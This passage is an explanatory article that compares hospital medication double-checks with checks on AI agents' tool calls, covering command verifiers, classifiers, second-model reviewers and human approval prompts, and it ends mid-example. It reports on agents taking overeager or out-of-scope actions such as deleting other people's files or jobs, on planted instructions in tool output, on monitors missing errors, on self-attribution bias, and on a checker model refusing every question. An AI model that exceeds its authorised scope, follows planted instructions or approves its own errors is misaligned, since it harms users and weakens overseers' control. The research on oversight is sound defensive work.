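Verifying a customer doesn't make the next write correct. An agent can still close the wrong account, just as a nurse can scan the right patient and draw up the wrong volume. The gate eliminated early writes, but the agent still failed about half of its tasks. In the runs without the gate, 27.8% of the agent's writes had details that differed from the reference solution, which makes wrong details about 20 times as common as early writes.

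### Checking that an action can work as written

Sometimes an agent's action can be checked against the computer itself. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested software that inspects an agent's shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) before they run. It checks whether the command is grammatical, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program accepts the options in the command. The software gets the list of accepted options from the program's help text. If the help text yields no list, the software lets the command through without judging the options.

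The benchmark contained 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 that Althoubi had made invalid in one of four ways.

| Version of the verifier | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands questioned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar and program name only | 50.0% | 0% |
| All checks | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All checks, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The benchmark's design guaranteed that the improvement in the last row would not come with additional missed errors. The ambiguous options are those with one dash and several letters, such as `-xzf`, which can be either one option or three run together. None of the planted errors took that form, so abstaining on these options could not miss any, though it might with real agents.

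The benchmark also makes the verifier look more useful than it would be where errors are rarer, because four in five of the commands tested were wrong. If only one command in 1,000 were wrong, as in the earlier worked example, even the 7.0% version would raise about 73 false alarms for each error it caught. Althoubi suggests blocking commands only for problems with grammar or the program name, and turning doubts about options into warnings that don't stop the agent. The checks take about 2.5 milliseconds once the software has read a program's help text, so nearly all the burden comes from false alarms.

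Many of these errors would do little damage anyway. A command that names a missing program fails with a message, and the agent can try again. But the command that deleted every matching branch would have passed all three checks. Althoubi says the verifier doesn't judge whether a valid command is a good idea.

Althoubi's more important results concern edits that go wrong without an error message. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone adds a line near the top before the edit takes effect. The agent then overwrites the wrong lines, and the software reports success. Althoubi took 640 edits to Python files, specified the correct result of each in advance, then shifted lines or changed the indentation before applying the edits.

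| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly | Applied wrongly with no error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quotes the old code, exact match required | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, spacing ignored | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, closest match accepted | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In the remaining cases, the edit failed visibly and the agent could try again. Quoting the old code lets the software check it against the file, much as a nurse checks a patient's wristband against a record. A line number, like a bed number, identifies the right target only if nothing has moved.

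Accepting the closest match worked well for simple edits, but the silent error rate rose to 39% for edits with several parts. Althoubi therefore built a stricter version. It accepts a unique match, ignoring spacing if necessary. If there isn't one, it accepts the closest match only if the similarity score is at least 0.90 and beats the runner-up by at least 0.20. Otherwise it doesn't apply the edit. The stricter version made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the simple edits after a shift, compared with 98% for the looser method.

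All these errors were artificial. Althoubi also tried 42 commands and 9 edits from a Claude model, but all of them were valid, so that test doesn't show how many of an agent's actual mistakes the software would catch.

### "Cancel my job"

In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared computer cluster. The agent looked up the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the user may have meant another job and the one the agent picked could have belonged to someone else.

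A doctor's order for morphine states the patient, drug, dose and time, but the user's three words gave only an action and the word "my". That is too little for a check like a barcode scan, though the cluster's records can supply some of the missing details. Suppose the user is working on a project called `sentiment`. The cluster is running a colleague's job, also called `sentiment`, and the user's own job, `sentiment-eval`. An agent that picks the job whose name is closest to the project's will delete the colleague's job.

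| Question | Where the answer is | Can a fixed rule settle it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the job exist? | The cluster's job list | Yes |
| Did the agent get the job's number from that list? | The log of earlier tool calls | Yes |
| Does the job belong to the user? | The owner's name in the job list | Yes, unless several people share an account |
| Does the user have only one job? | The job list | Yes |
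| If there are several, which one did the user mean? | Perhaps the conversation | No |
| Would the user still cancel a job that is nearly finished? | Only the user knows | No |

The colleague's job passes the first two checks, since it exists and the agent found it in the list. It would also pass Althoubi's similarity test, because its name matches the project exactly. But similar names are poor evidence of who owns a job, even though similar code is good evidence that the software has found the right place for an edit.

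The ownership check is the one that protects the colleague. Auto mode's classifier can't make this check from the job list, because Anthropic withholds tool results from it in case they contain planted instructions. An ordinary program can safely read the owner's name and compare it with the user's account, because it won't follow any instructions planted in the list.

Once the software has ruled out other people's jobs, `sentiment-eval` is the only candidate, and a rule could reasonably let the agent cancel it. If the user also has a job called `sentiment-train`, the rule can detect that the request is ambiguous but can't resolve it. If the user had complained ten minutes earlier that the evaluation was using the wrong data, a person or another AI model reading the conversation would probably know which job to cancel, but the complaint isn't in the job list.

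The hospital finding therefore applies to the parts of a tool call that someone other than the agent has recorded, such as an owner, a customer's verified identity or an amount the user specified. The 41% figure is not a forecast for agents, because it depends on how often nurses make each kind of error and how much of the dose the packet fixes in advance.

An agent can also obtain the missing order by asking the user, for example, whether to cancel job 4127, `sentiment-eval`, running since 9:10. If the user agrees, the gate can compare the deletion with a specific target and reject any call that names a different job. But the agent chose the job in the question, so if the user agrees without reading the name, a match shows only that the call is consistent with the agent's guess.

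## Choosing a second checker

An agent can use a cluster's job list to rule out a colleague's job, but the list cannot show which of the user's own jobs the user meant. Deciding that takes judgment, and the agent has already used its own to pick one. A gate can add a second judge, such as another nurse on a ward or another AI model for a tool call. The value of a second judge depends on how many errors it catches that the first judge missed.

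### Everyday double-checking in Sydney

The Sydney study mentioned earlier is the most detailed look at what a second nurse's check adds in ordinary work. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts, without knowing which doses had been double-checked. The researchers counted every administration error except timing errors.

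Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did one for 36 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 (92.5%), they did a primed check, often just one nurse telling the other a detail such as the drug's name. The remaining 231 doses got an incomplete check or none.

Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. After the researchers adjusted for 13 features of the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where below 1 means fewer errors with a double check. The interval is wide, partly because so few doses went unchecked, and it includes a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error. So the study doesn't establish that primed checks are useless, and it provides almost no evidence about independent ones.

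Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, which were mostly lower-risk drugs such as vitamins and creams. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of them and made 29 errors per 100 of those doses, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Independent checking can't explain the difference, because only seven of the 416 checks were independent.

Differences in who asked for a check, and when, may explain the result. Nurses were more likely to ask if they had under two years' experience, were not multitasking, or were working after 6 p.m. The analysis adjusted for these factors, but not for anything the observers couldn't see. A nurse with time to find a colleague may also have time to prepare the dose carefully, in which case the apparent benefit of the check would come from the first nurse's care. On the other hand, a nurse may ask for a check because a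 dose looks odd to her. The checked doses would then have been riskier to begin with, and the odds ratio would understate the benefit of checking.

Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the search for a second nurse. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She led the Sydney study and now belongs to a coalition working to end the requirement. She also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase there over 40 months and 4,417 patients.

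### Checks done independently

Supporters of double-checking could reply that the Sydney nurses weren't doing it properly. For a long time nobody could test this, because only three of the 13 studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

One earlier trial did show that two nurses could catch more errors than one. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), 33% of the pairs assigned to double-check a simulated patient's drugs identified planted errors, compared with 9% of the pairs assigned to single-check, so most pairs in both groups missed them. In some double-checking pairs, one nurse had doubts and the other talked her out of them or hurried her along.

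Evidence that independence itself matters comes from outside medicine. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. They were more accurate when they checked independently than when they checked together. They also did better at matching one item against another than at tasks that required analysis. This is a reason to leave matching to a scanner, but the second checker would then be left with the analysis, which participants did less well.

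In March 2026, Westbrook's team published a randomized trial of independent checks in a simulated ward. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs for two hours. Each pair gave some sets of drugs with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. The sets contained planted errors, which the nurses had 640 chances to catch.

| Nurses | Caught by one nurse | Caught with an independent double check | Expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated |
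| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Independent checks caught more errors overall, but only among experienced nurses. For early-career nurses, the apparent decline from 73.0% to 67.0% could be due to chance. The double checks took about five minutes longer per set of drugs. According to Westbrook, nurses overwhelmingly said they couldn't do independent checks on a busy ward.

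### Why pairs catch less than the arithmetic predicts

The last column of the table comes from multiplying miss rates. If one nurse misses 33.7% of errors and a second nurse misses 33.7% of those, both miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%, so the pair should catch 88.6%. The pairs in the trial caught 77.7%, so they missed about twice as many errors as predicted. If the first nurse worked as well as she would have alone, the second caught only about a third of the errors the first missed.

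Shared blind spots could account for the whole gap. Suppose every nurse catches half of the planted errors and misses 67.4% of the other, harder half. One nurse still misses 33.7% of all the errors. But two nurses both miss 45.4% of the hard errors, which is 22.7% of the total, so the pair catches 77.3%. Both nurses in this example work as hard as they would alone, but the second mostly finds errors that the first has already found.

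Social loafing, in which people make less effort because they rely on others, could also explain the trial's result. Suppose the nurses' misses are unrelated, but each nurse relies a little on the other and catches 52.8% of errors instead of 66.3%. The pair then misses 0.472 × 0.472, or 22.3%, as in the trial. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that a double check can shift responsibility from one nurse to the other.

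The trial gives some evidence of how large this effect is. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors when working in pairs than alone. This figure must describe individual nurses, since the two nurses in a pair together caught more errors than one working alone. If each nurse in a pair were 10% less likely to detect an error, the pair's expected catch rate would fall from 88.6% to 83.7%, a drop equal to a little under half of the gap.

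The results by experience also suggest that double checking reduces effort, at least among newer nurses. Experienced nurses caught 82.5% of errors with a double check (margin of error 77.0% to 86.8%), which is consistent with the 86.5% expected if the two nurses' misses were unrelated. Early-career nurses fell far short of their expected rate, catching 67.0% with a double check compared with 73.0% with a single check. Shared blind spots could keep the second nurse from catching anything new, but they can't make a pair worse than one nurse, because the pair still catches everything the first nurse does. If this drop is real, something must have made the first nurse less effective. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. These comparisons are rough, since the two nurses in a pair may have had different amounts of experience.

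To compare nurses with AI models, it helps to put both causes into one number. If two checkers each miss a share q of errors, the share they both miss is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

where r is the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, the misses are unrelated. When r is 1, the two checkers miss exactly the same errors and the second adds nothing. The trial's overall result corresponds to an r of about 0.49, whatever the mix of blind spots and lost effort behind it.

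### Whether models make the same mistakes

An AI model that checks another model's work is unlikely to be less careful because it isn't working alone, but it may well miss the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

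A checker used as a gate tends to approve the errors it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models marked wrong answers as right when those answers matched their own, and so overrated models weaker than themselves.

Buying the checker from a different company helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on the first set of questions, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The models in this study are now old, but this trend gives little reason to expect their successors to share fewer errors.

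Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this overlap costs a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

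9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the best member was 6.5 percentage points more accurate than the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Two checkers that each miss 33.7% of errors would together catch about 80% if we replace r with Kohli's correlation. The nurses caught 77.7%. The comparison is rough because judging sentences isn't much like checking drugs, but it gives no reason to think two models are a worse pair than two nurses.

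Results on other tasks are less reassuring. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested whether language models repeated 84 confident errors made by a different kind of model. They repeated them in 218 of 252 verdicts, when about 121 were expected. One possible reason is that the written criteria clearly supported one answer and the official label gave another. Every judge that followed the criteria would then be marked wrong in the same way, and adding judges wouldn't help.

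The most direct test of a second checker is Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?* Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7%.

Two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the outside reviewer may have helped because it was good at reviewing, not because it was different. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also could not verify most of the records from the Claude reviews, and the comparison counts planted errors found, not false alarms.

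If a developer uses the same model as agent and checker, the checker should run in a fresh session rather than continue the agent's. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate actions they have just taken as safer and more correct than identical actions with no stated author. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. A fresh session may not remove the problem entirely. In Song's experiment, it improved reviews only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

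### When each agent leaves safety to the others

When several agents share a job, the effect can be similar to that of people making less effort in a group, though the cause may be different. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made up of copies of the same model on the same tasks. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

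In each team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and eight coders each wrote one. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Another AI model read the transcripts to see where things had gone wrong. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix the problem. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. The 84% figure may be somewhat too high because the model reading the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although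 it had to support every judgment with a quotation.

The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. It differs from a nurse making less effort, because the coders did their assigned work. They treated a failure of the whole system as outside their job, which would have been sensible if someone else had been in charge of that system.

Adding reviewers did not reliably fix this. Srinivasan and colleagues tried assigning each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They got the best results by making one coder responsible for the safety of the finished software, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

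The other tasks give weaker support to this explanation. When agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents, at 3 points. Diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were versions of Claude, and the agents were building software or writing consulting proposals, not approving single actions. Still, a developer who adds a checker to a team of agents should make sure it examines the combined result and can act on any problems it finds.

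### What Claude Code's classifier sees

Claude Code's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, which could mislead it, or tool output, which could contain planted instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when it also read the agent's prose and tool output, perhaps because the agent's account biased its judgment. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had clearly requested, because it couldn't see the requests.

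Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts that don't depend on the agent's account. For example, before the agent sends code to a repository, the classifier now checks whether the repository is public or private, because the same command could be routine if it is private and a leak if it is public.

The classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick judgment, with instructions to block if in doubt. If that stage decides to block, the same model reviews the same material again, this time with reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and artificial attempts to leak data.

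| | False alarms in 10,000 real tool calls | Misses in 52 real overeager actions | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick judgment only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A developer who adds a second checker has to decide whether it should catch more errors or interrupt less often. On a ward, either nurse can stop a dose, so a second nurse can add both catches and false alarms. Claude Code's classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages flag it, so the second stage reduces false alarms but increases misses. It clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also allows about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly flagged. It reviews only flagged actions, so it can't catch any that the first stage missed.

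The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine actions out of 52. But it is more relevant to honest use than the result for artificial leaks, because in these cases an agent was trying to do its job and went too far.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent rather than danger. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

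### Limits that the user never stated

Some of these mistakes may come less from the checker's judgment than from what the user left out. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up branches. An answer key specified which items each agent was allowed to change.

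The checkers let through most of the actions that went beyond those limits: 13 of 24 in Claude Code, 28 of 35 in Qwen Code and 78 of 84 in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions. The checker was not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one in any of the three products.

But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own. A checker could not have known that rule, though a cautious one might have refused because the request was vague. Anthropic's instructions to its classifier lean toward refusing in such cases.

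Switching to a stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues tried it, misses rose slightly in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the new model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer any of the second-stage questions, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. False alarms rose from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 permitted actions.

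Stating the limits in each request did work. The researchers added a sentence saying, for example, that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a particular user and component. They then had the same checkers review the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
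| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's checker, unlike a barcode scanner, did not always give the same result for the same input, which is why its 67% differs from the 13 of 24 above. Over three rounds with the same 24 actions and the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16.

Yang and colleagues also had nine models check the actions under a common procedure, varying what the models could see. With the original requests, the models missed 58% of the forbidden actions, and 62% when they could also read the output of earlier tool calls. When the limits were stated, they missed 9%, and 2% when they could also read the tool output. Tool output can show that a file belongs to a colleague, for example, but this helps a checker only if it knows that colleagues' files are off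 limits.

This affects how much Anthropic gives up by hiding tool output from its classifier. Hiding it makes little difference when requests are vague, but once users state their limits, the missing information could account for a good share of the remaining misses. Ordinary software could supply some of that information, such as the owner's name, and could enforce a simple limit like "only my files" without the classifier.

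These results are a best case because the researchers took the limits from the answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of them. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits included, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs, so the added sentence had prevented forbidden actions before any checker was involved.

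## Asking a person to approve

If an agent asks before acting, the user can still enforce a limit they forgot to state. For example, when the agent requests permission to delete some files, the user may notice that half of them belong to a colleague. Human approval relies on the user's knowledge, which no log or second model fully captures, but it helps only if the user reads the request and understands what the action would do.

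### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested this in an experiment it published in August 2026, which is also the source of the catch rates used earlier. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers approved or rejected permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

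The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many both allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to a developer who already has a classifier and is considering adding human approval. Of the 116 commands the classifier missed, people caught only 6, or about 5%. If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. With a 5% catch rate, the $18,500 threshold calculated earlier for adding a ten-second approval rises to nearly $49,000.

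The share of dangerous commands that people caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles alert fatigue in hospitals, but fatigue may not explain all of it, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

The testers had some reasons to be less careful than real users, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, although they didn't know the evaluation was about permission prompts.

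Each tester saw only one planted command, so nobody could learn from an earlier one. With only one result per tester, the 13.6% could mean either that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. A company would want to know which, because in the second case it could choose reviewers who read the prompts.

The experiment also left out the main advantage of a human approver. The classifier's misses in real use were mostly mistakes about consent, and a real user knows what they meant by "Clean up the PR". A tester working on an assigned task with an obviously dangerous command doesn't have that knowledge.

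The testers also were not expert reviewers of systems they ran themselves. Anthropic's earlier engineering post called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The company advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand, and some customers do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the technology company Gusto who leaves auto mode and verifies each tool call by hand when he works on production systems. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Neither company reports how many errors these reviews catch.

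### Studies in which people caught more

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

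In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to review an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Even with only a short description of each action, the volunteers refused 45% of the requests that broke the instructions.

In both studies, bad requests were common, the sessions were short, and reviewing was the participants' whole job. Real users are usually trying to get something else done, as Anthropic's testers were when they met one bad request among perhaps dozens of good ones. The 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) also had other work to do, such as choosing the best job candidate with an agent's help. Only 8.6% of them noticed that an attacker had compromised the agent, for example through a note hidden in a résumé.

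The studies also differ in that a user might welcome some of Yan's overreaching actions, which makes approving them unlike approving a command that wipes a disk. Of the 34 people who reviewed actions one by one, 30 let the agent make an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

Expecting an error seems to help people catch it, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect the standard tests didn't catch. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

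### Why people reject plans but not commands

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more.

The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate, because the right answer to them was always to refuse. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people approve without reading. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands.

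Some evidence suggests that people read commands less closely than an agent's other output. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Neither survey compared commands with plans, and both relied on self-reports.

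Plans may also be wrong more often. An agent writes its plan early, when it has to guess the most about what the user wants, and a plan contains many decisions. Suppose users object to 3% of an agent's decisions, whether in plans or separate commands, and the decisions are independent. If users reject any plan containing a decision they object to, they will reject about 39% of plans with 16 decisions. On these assumptions, the whole gap could arise without anyone reading plans more closely than commands.

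Developers' reasons for intervening fit this explanation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Both problems are easier to see in a plan than in a single command. Only 34% had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

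A third possibility is that users reject plans in order to edit them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers and agents planning together to work out what the task requires before work begins. A user who sends back a plan with "use the existing library instead" has rejected it but may think it was mostly fine. Users have less to negotiate with a command. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach, which would also make rejection rates easier to interpret.

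An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a request to approve a command for others. If users caught it more often in the plan, closer reading would be the likely reason. Until then, the 39% is weak evidence that moving approval from commands to plans would make an agent safer. A plan also leaves details open, so a user who approves "remove old branches" hasn't seen which branches the command will select.

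### Telling people what to look for

Hospital research suggests that reviewers do better when they have something specific to check. In a simulation published in 2010, ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps, some with planted errors, that an actor playing another nurse had set up. Each nurse checked seven pumps with the unit's existing checklist and seven with a revised one.

The existing checklist had an instruction at the top to compare the drug label with the patient's armband, but didn't list this as a step. Nurses using it caught 3 of 20 errors in which the drug was for a different patient. With a revised checklist that made the comparison an explicit step, they caught 16 of 20. The checks took no longer on average, even though nurses had to go to the bedside for the new step.

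The revised checklist also included a reminder of the five rights and an instruction to stop and ask whether the order made sense. These additions were meant to help nurses catch clinical errors, where the pump matched the order but the order was wrong for the patient. Nurses caught none of the 30 clinical errors with either checklist.

Clinical errors are harder to spot than a wrong name, so the comparison between specific and general instructions isn't entirely fair. A specific instruction might have missed the clinical errors too. But both checklists were tested on identity errors, and the explicit step made a large difference there. For an agent, the equivalent of the general reminder is a prompt such as "Are you sure you want to continue?"

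Dissanayake and colleagues found a similar pattern among people reviewing an agent's code. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Across all the tasks with hidden defects, participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, and in 26 of those 28 they had run a check aimed at a particular requirement.

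In 65 of the other 71 cases, participants did more than the mandatory test, but in 23 they only repeated an existing example or asked the agent in general terms to check its own work. They were also poor judges of whether they had succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Specific instructions can make a reviewer too strict. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested this on AI models that operate phone apps and answer permission pop-ups. One version of the instructions told the model to check whether the task required the permission. Another told it to identify the task and the permission, then judge whether the permission was strictly necessary. The step-by-step version nearly eliminated risky approvals, but the models also granted far fewer of the permissions they needed. People may not respond the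 same way, but a test of a new prompt should count good requests refused as well as bad ones caught.

### Showing the consequence

Many approval prompts omit information a careful reader would need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

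Hossain and colleagues measured the effect of showing more information in an approval prompt. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then ask for approval to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

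Each of the 80 volunteers used one of four prompts for 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
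| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version quoted the user's restriction and listed the exact tool, file and recipient. It also stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind this statement. The version didn't label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the restriction.

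Most of the improvement came from adding information. The final step, which only reorganized that information, reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad requests whether they saw the log or the reorganized version. The third prompt added the user's instructions and the log together, so we can't tell which helped more.

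Reviewers took about 17 seconds longer with the fullest prompt than with the short description, and caught 31 more of every 100 bad requests. At $100 an hour, the extra time costs 47 cents per request. If one request in 1,000 is bad, that is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $1,500. This estimate ignores good requests that reviewers refuse.

Reviewers using the fullest prompt refused 14% of good requests. If they kept doing so when only one request in 1,000 was bad, they would refuse nearly 190 good requests for every bad one they caught. They would probably become more lenient well before then, and so catch fewer bad requests. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which prompt to use than about how many errors reviewers would catch in practice.

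The software that gathered the evidence could also do some of the reviewing. In a separate test without people, it flagged 107 of 120 violations and raised 5 false alarms on 120 permitted actions. When the researchers let it block actions, one agent's unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks. Hossain and colleagues suggest leaving clear cases to the software and, when evidence is missing, asking a person and stating in the prompt what is missing.

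### Rewriting a prompt

Consider the agent that a user told to "clean up old branches". A vague approval prompt might read:

> The agent wants to run a Git command to clean up old branches. Allow?

A user who reads this carefully still can't tell that the command would delete branches from the team's server. Here is a more useful version, with invented details:

> Delete 14 branches from your team's server?
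>
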